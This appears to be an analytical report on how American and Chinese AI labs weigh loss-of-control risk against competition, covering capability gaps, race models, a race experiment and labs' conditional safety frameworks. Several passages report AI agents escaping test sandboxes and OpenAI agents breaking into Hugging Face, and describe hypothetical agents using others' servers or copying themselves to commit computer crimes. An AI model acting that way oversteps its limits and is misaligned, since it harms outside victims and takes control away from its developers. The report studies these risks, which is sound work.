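# How Chinese and American AI labs respond to evidence of loss-of-control risk under competition

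## The labs, the risk and what counts as a response

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. Most are American or Chinese, and their newest products are agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In 2026 agents from developers in both countries escaped closed test environments, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events added to an existing concern about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct.

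A lab worried about loss of control can test for longer, hold a product back or slow its research, but its rivals may do none of these things. To judge how labs behave in that position, readers need to know who the labs are, how closely they compete, and how to tell a real response from a symbolic one.

### The companies

The main American labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the top as a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access. Private users pay a monthly subscription, while businesses pay by the token, a fragment of a word, when their software sends requests to a model on the lab's machines. Google and Meta can also fund an AI lab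 from their advertising income, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot.

China has many more labs. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, out of Tsinghua University. MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are start-ups. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants whose shopping, video and gaming businesses fund their research. Gul lists several others, including a food-delivery company, and thinks the Chinese labs compete as fiercely with one another as with the American ones.

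According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. The download is free, so the start-ups earn their money by running the models for customers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's price for that model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Moonshot also gave itself a twelve-day head start as the only seller. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company announced the model on 23 October 2026 and set 4 November as the date for publishing the weights.

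As challengers, Chinese labs probably have three reasons to give their weights away. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. A lab that is short of chips can let other firms supply the computing power to serve users. A free model is also good advertising in a market where dozens of companies sell similar products.

Releasing a model's weights matters for safety because nobody can reverse it. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw a model while it is closed, but permanently lose those options once the weights are released.

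### How far apart they are

Epoch AI measures how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model's score was last at or below the best Chinese model's score that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

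The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), or one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then checked when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

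DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks before it saw any scores, and some of its tests were private, so no developer could have trained for those.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, and K3 beat the best American models in a test of web-page coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates that K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which leans heavily towards agent work and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch score.

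Both of those figures are based on when American models reached the level K3 had in July. scaling01 instead estimated how long Chinese labs will need to match the best American model of that spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months from that model's release. The forecast fits straight lines to a handful of models, but it shows why a lab's lead can be larger than the usual figure suggests.

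K3 was further behind in computer intrusion, the skill an agent would need to break out of a test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also set 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of them, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

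Moonshot has since narrowed the gap. In October, K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, as Franzen reported, though EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in December. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is that the best open-weight models from any country are four months behind the best closed ones on average. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate for general ability. The shorter figures mostly come from tests of everyday usefulness or tests the developer picked.

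The gap in compute, the stock of specialised chips that train and run models, is much wider. Analysts count compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of chips from the main manufacturers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's supply. This implies a world total of about 20 million, of which the five companies held about 14 million.

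The best indication of China's total compute is an estimate of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total of about 2 million, a seventh of what the five American companies own. This total is uncertain because the smuggling estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the total excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which draws on company accounts, studies of data centres and the electrical power that labs report.

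*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, does count the rented chips. It projects an American advantage of 7 to 1 in 2027 if Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, and 12 to 1 if it strictly enforces controls on chips and rentals. Both figures are scenarios that depend on how fast China's own chip factories grow.

### Two kinds of pressure

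A lab that considers holding back has to think about other companies and about another country, and the two pressures work differently.

Companies compete with one another for customers, staff and investors, and the gaps between them are small. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol thirty days later. An American lab that delays a release by two months can therefore lose its position among American labs while every Chinese model is still behind. The field is more crowded in China, where a customer who dislikes one open-weight model can download another the same day.

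Governments also care about the contest between countries because they expect the best AI to bring military and economic power. The gap between the two countries is several months in capability and a multiple in compute. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight technology controls believe the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too.

The remedies differ as well. A national law that binds every lab in the country removes much of the pressure between companies, but may add to the pressure between countries. A lab can also easily cite China when the rival it fears is domestic. The figures offer a rough check, since a six-week delay does not use up a six-month lead. People who expect AI to start building its own successors soon would reject that comparison. They think whoever gets there first may gain a permanent lead, so six weeks could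 matter a great deal. Much of the disagreement over how long a lab can wait depends on whether they are right.

### Evidence of loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot dependably stop it. This is narrower than harm from AI. A thief who uses a model to rob a bank has not lost control of it, because the model is doing what its user wants. If an agent leaves its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a lab tests it, and staff shut it down within the hour, the incident falls short of the full definition but is still evidence about the risk.

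The cleanest evidence comes from laboratory tests. Researchers build a situation in which a model could deceive them or get around its limits, run it many times and count how often the model does so. They can then change one detail and run it again. But the situation is artificial, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Many tests also measure only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can carry out such an attack when told to, but not whether it would do so unasked.

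Incidents on real systems, such as the Hugging Face break-in, can't be dismissed as artificial. But each happens only once, under uncontrolled conditions, and the company with the most to lose often holds the records. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each lab looks and how much it publishes, so a lab with no known incidents may simply have poor monitoring.

Expert argument has to cover systems that do not exist yet. Experts use what they know about how developers train models to predict the behavior of much more capable ones. No count can settle these arguments, and the people making them often have a commercial interest. Anthropic, which thinks AI that builds its own successors would be dangerous enough to justify speed limits, sells AI. Jensen Huang, who played the prospect down, ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. These interests don't make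 either argument wrong, but they are a reason to look at what a company does as well as what its leaders predict.

### A scale of response

Suppose an agent at an invented lab, Larkspur, escapes its sandbox during a coding test and uses a stranger's server overnight. Larkspur could respond at any of four levels.

| Level | What the lab does | Larkspur's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | Expresses concern or an intention | The chief executive writes that safety comes first at Larkspur |
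| 2. Disclosure | Gives outsiders facts they did not have | Larkspur publishes the agent's actions hour by hour and names the setting its staff got wrong |
| 3. Changed practice | Alters how it builds, tests or guards its models | Larkspur cuts its test machines off from the internet and puts a person on watch during long runs |
| 4. Costly restraint | Accepts a delay, a withheld product or lost revenue | Larkspur holds the finished model back for ten weeks, and a large customer signs with a rival |

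The levels rise with how much the lab gives up, because that separates conviction from public relations. They do not rank usefulness, so unplugging the test machines might prevent more harm than the ten weeks despite ranking lower. A change that a lab has announced but nobody has seen in operation counts as a statement. A delay because the chips arrived late does not count as a response.

An open-weight lab can respond at the fourth level, by holding a model back, only before it publishes the weights. Moonshot had exclusive sales of K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights, and that was its last chance to withhold them.

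### Whether the incident caused the change

If Larkspur tests its next model for longer, the escape may not be the reason. Larkspur may have planned the longer tests before the incident, a new law may require them, or the next model may simply be harder to test. Even restraint that sets a lab back can have a cause other than loss-of-control risk. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after film studios threatened to sue. In July, scaling01 guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their strongest models back because of legal uncertainty. The Hugging Face break-in, a safety scare, and the release of Kimi K3, a competitive one, both happened in July 2026, so a change at an American lab in August could be a response to either.

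Comparing a lab's behavior before and after its incident is a start, provided the earlier period is long enough to show a trend. If Larkspur's testing periods were already getting longer with every model, the escape explains less of any later increase.

A second comparison is between labs that had an incident and labs that did not. If Larkspur goes from 20 days of testing to 50 after an incident, while a rival with no incident goes from 20 to 40, industry-wide causes probably account for 20 of Larkspur's 30 extra days, which leaves ten for the incident. But ten is too low if news of Larkspur's escape frightened the rival's staff into testing longer. The comparison can also mislead because labs with incidents may differ from the others to begin with, by running more agents or monitoring them better.

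With perhaps a dozen labs to compare, statistics can't establish whether an incident caused a lab to change course, so much of the evidence has to come from dated documents. If the lab had written a plan for the change before the incident, that is strong evidence against the incident being the cause. The best evidence for it is that the lab moved a release date it had already announced and gave the incident as the reason.

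## Race models and a race experiment

Because there are so few labs to compare, it helps to start with theoretical predictions of how they will behave. A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals trade safety for speed to win a prize. It shows which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, and some of its predictions can be compared with real events, but it can't establish what a real lab will do.

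### Why a careful lab cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

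A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the invented lab Larkspur has one rival, Foxglove, µ and e both equal 1, and neither lab knows how capable either of them is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong, and each expects a payoff of 0.5. If Larkspur alone lowers its safety to 0.9, its score rises by 0.1 and its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI would work nine times in ten, so Larkspur expects a payoff of 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, which is more than it expects with full precautions.

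Foxglove has the same incentive, so both labs keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 would give Larkspur only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so it stops. Each lab still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster, and each lab's expected payoff is half what it was at the start.

With n teams, the stopping point is s = µ / (e × n), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. At this point, two effects of a small cut in safety balance. The cut raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds danger, which a team bears only when it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it has less reason to worry about its own shortcuts.

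Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three labs instead of two | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
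| Capability counts twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, more enmity raises the risk, and more rivals usually do too. But if labs know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than shortcuts, extra labs lower the risk by making it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. More information also raises the risk, which surprised the authors. A lab that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all labs' capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at e = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second lab gives a safety level of 0.3, and a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions.

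The finding on information may not carry over to a race that lasts for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. They found that pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI abilities grow, is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. In a long race, a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond, and the rival knows this. Fudenberg and Koh's result, which favors transparency, seems the better guide because real labs release models every few months.

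Enmity is the part of Armstrong's model that best fits the contest between countries. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. In Armstrong's terms, they fear that talk of winning would raise enmity on both sides.

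### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Armstrong's model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how much time is lost to racing. Gan (2026) tried to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs already have AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and they are heading for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two stages the takeoff period. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

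Running a capable model adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more with each increase in capability. Knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers, so a slower lab reaches each capability level better prepared. In the baseline, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs. Otherwise every lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses together. A lab that arrives a year before both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

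Gan then calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. If a common rule set one speed for all the labs, this threshold would be r, the rate at which they discount later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a racing lab, the threshold is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

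The difference has two causes. Each lab ignores the losses that its speed could impose on the other two, which turns r into 3r. The rest of the difference comes from competition for the prize. Extra speed lets a single lab take business from a rival, but it gains the industry as a whole nothing, because some lab will win the prize however slowly the industry moves.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
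|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The top row is an input to the model, and the 69 months are its result. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at exactly that speed.

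The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If the labs instead start by counting the full danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39%. Neither order is more correct, because each force strengthens the other. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

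In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research. If the labs also kept to a common speed, the chance would be 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates the shift to capability research, since its labs earn nothing from customers and lose nothing by cutting them off, but a shift in that direction is plausible. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six American companies volunteered for safety audits without limiting their speed.

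Restraint by a single lab also achieves little. If one lab slows to the speed set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan's most surprising result is that labs slow to the coordinated pace without any rule about speed if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also speeds up and endangers the whole industry in the same proportion, so each lab makes the same trade-off between speed and danger that a common rule would set.

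Chinese labs' open-weight releases are far from this ideal. A lab that releases trained parameters does not share everything it learned in producing them, and Moonshot kept a twelve-day head start on K3.1 Pro. Gan lists delay, private research and foreign rivals' access to published findings among the ways real openness falls short. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the result does not account for people who would misuse what the labs publish. The result gives no reason to expect open-weight labs in today's market to race less.

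### What depends on the calibration

The order of the outcomes is more reliable than their size. As long as a month's delay removes more danger the faster the labs are going, it follows algebraically that racing labs move fastest, labs with no competition come next, and labs under a common rule are slowest. This order also held when Gan doubled the length of the racing takeoff to 36 months, with takeoff under the common rule taking 84 months.

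The size of these effects depends on the assumed risk from racing. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%. If racing carries a chance below about 12%, the contest accounts for none of the gap, because impatience and indifference to other labs' losses would be enough to push research past half of compute. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

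The model also assumes that safety research works. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk under a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed that the figure also applies to a pause. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only expose them for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them. Anyone who doubts that extra months produce useful safety knowledge therefore has reason to reject the 69-month figure, whatever they think about competition.

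### People in a race

These models assume that labs calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed data from 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing against one other company.

Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

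Players who won or tied risked losing everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Some Unsafe play made sense even with the 90% maximum, because a player whose rival always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, with a 10% risk of losing it.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In a group added later with a 10% maximum, the figure was 64%, so the level of risk had some effect at the low end. The researchers also measured players' attitude to risk by letting them pick one of six gambles, but this did not predict their choices.

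The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest version of the regression, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler version that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could be due to chance.

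The rules of the game also encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because a player who finished second never faced the setback. Someone far behind could therefore choose Unsafe at almost no risk, whereas a real lab can cause an accident even when it is losing the race.

The rival's last move mattered much more. In the same regression, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of doing so too, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes cause. This association was statistically significant in every version of the regression that included the rival's last move. It narrowly missed significance in their preregistered analysis (p = 0.057), but it is still the result most worth applying to real cases.

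In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game in place of people, including versions with three to five players. The models differed in how they reacted to being ahead or behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the game, so their choices are poor evidence about strategy.

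### When rivals compete on safety

All these models assume that safety only slows a company down, but customers pay for safety in many products. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed the economics of accidents and found no general rule that competition makes products more dangerous. When products are close substitutes, a company can take customers from a rival by being safer, and sometimes spends more on safety than society would want. A good reputation helps when customers can't judge safety themselves, and companies that harm people can end up in court.

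AI fits this account in part. A chatbot that invents company policies embarrasses the business that uses it, so a lab that fixes the problem gains customers. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects fierce competition to produce a lot of this kind of safety work. Customers also don't want agents that delete their files, so the market should push labs to keep agents under control in everyday use.

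Reputation protects less against rare disasters that harm outsiders. The victims are not customers who can take their business elsewhere, and a lab that prevents an accident nobody has seen yet has little to advertise. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious computer crimes before anyone stops it. That was hypothetical in 2025, but it resembles the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was also not a customer. Reputation also protects less in a crowded market of similar products, and the Chinese open-weight market fits that description better than the American one.

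Courts could fill part of this gap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which competition forces companies to deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. A large enough private liability removes those conditions, and sharing the prize among the companies also helps. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages loses its deterrent effect for the largest accidents.

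Financial trouble weakens the incentive further, because a company that expects to run out of money soon has less to lose from an accident. Trout cites studies in which firms with thin margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These studies may be better evidence about trailing labs than the experiment because they cover real companies, but they concern a shortage of money, not a lower position in a race.

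The counter-argument therefore holds for failures that customers see but is weak for large-scale loss of control. Ordinary competition will provide some protection against these rarer events if the same work prevents both kinds of failure, for example if better monitoring of customers' agents also catches an agent escaping from a test.

### Predictions for the real cases

The clearest prediction is that a trailing lab takes more risk than a leading one, for instance by testing for less time or releasing a model with weaker safeguards. In Armstrong's version where labs know only their own capability, weaker labs choose less safety. In the version where capabilities are public, the leader chooses less safety when its lead shrinks. If that is right, American labs should have become less careful after Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026. The two predictions can both be true, but they need separate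 evidence.

If labs copy each other as the players in the experiment did, a rushed release by one should soon lead to rushed releases by others, and a visible delay should spread too. In Gan's model, labs respond only partially to restraint, so a lab that slows down alone should see its rivals slow down a little at most. This affects whether safety promises that depend on rivals' behavior can hold.

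Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, may either race or pace when it is in a middle range, and can no longer sustain endless racing as a stable outcome when it is high. If an escape convinced several labs that the danger was greater than they had thought, they might switch from racing to pacing, which would appear as costly restraint at more than one company. In the experiment, by contrast, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no effect. A lab that already believed the danger was high might likewise not change its behavior after an incident.

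If Trout is right, labs will fix problems that customers notice before they fix problems inside their own test systems. If Gan is right and a government requires more safety work without limiting speed, labs will make up the lost time elsewhere, for example by moving compute from customers to research.

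## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each adopted one voluntarily, and all three frameworks include terms that depend on what competitors do. Race models predict that a lab will cut corners when a rival gets close. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the labs had used these frameworks to tell the public what they would do in that position.

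### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, in which case OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

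Under Section 4.3, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area after rigorously confirming what the rival did. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and provide evidence that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

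Suppose Foxglove publishes the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. Larkspur has a similar model and had planned to vet every customer. Under a clause like OpenAI's, which requires a lab to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, Larkspur could drop the vetting and block only the most obvious attacks, because that is still more than Foxglove does. The minimum level of protection the clause requires therefore depends on the least careful lab.

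The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once anyone can download Foxglove's model, Larkspur can truthfully argue that its own release adds little danger, and so can every lab after it. If Foxglove's release creates a 10% chance of a disastrous attack and ten other labs each add one percentage point, those ten labs together double the risk to 20%, even though each adds little.

OpenAI also considers its rivals when judging whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes this assessment, and one factor it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless competitor could therefore make a modest safeguard look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its standard, and so without any public acknowledgement. The committee only makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief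 executive picks, makes the final decision.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework came out shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, commercial pressure may have changed OpenAI's practice before the company added an exception to its policy that depends on what rivals do.

The framework also has a rule that doesn't mention rivals. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

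OpenAI halted only part of its work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing already met the company's strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until they did. The commitment's wording allows this, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The trigger did constrain OpenAI, but less than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI did not cite any rival's behavior as a reason to continue.

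OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. The company thinks the document, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act, does not replace the one being rewritten.

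### How Anthropic gave up its pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter. It required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind, according to the wording quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

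In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it more bluntly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

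Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one lab pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, it says, the least careful labs set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

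The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, and hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check that it follows its procedures. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic had promised restraint that could put it at a disadvantage, and it has mostly replaced that promise with commitments to disclose information.

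The remaining promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. These could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or would coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself had plausibly caused. Whether Anthropic must delay such a model depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
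| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several labs are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

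The last row describes a case that Anthropic's text does not cover, and it is the case most like today's market. Anthropic's promises weaken as its lead shrinks, just as the leader's precautions do in Armstrong's race model.

Anthropic has not ruled out pausing in a close race, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the table doesn't cover. If its main justification for going ahead is the danger from other labs, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and governments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must then both approve the report. These requirements make the justification more awkward to use, but they don't limit how dangerous the model may be.

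Google DeepMind's commitment is the loosest. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the careless rival.

### Whether a conditional promise is worth having

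The best argument for these clauses is that a careful lab that stops alone lets a careless one take the lead. OpenAI has also moved towards this view. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for labs to act together on pacing, with governments changing the incentives. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a 30 November post in which OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind and that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

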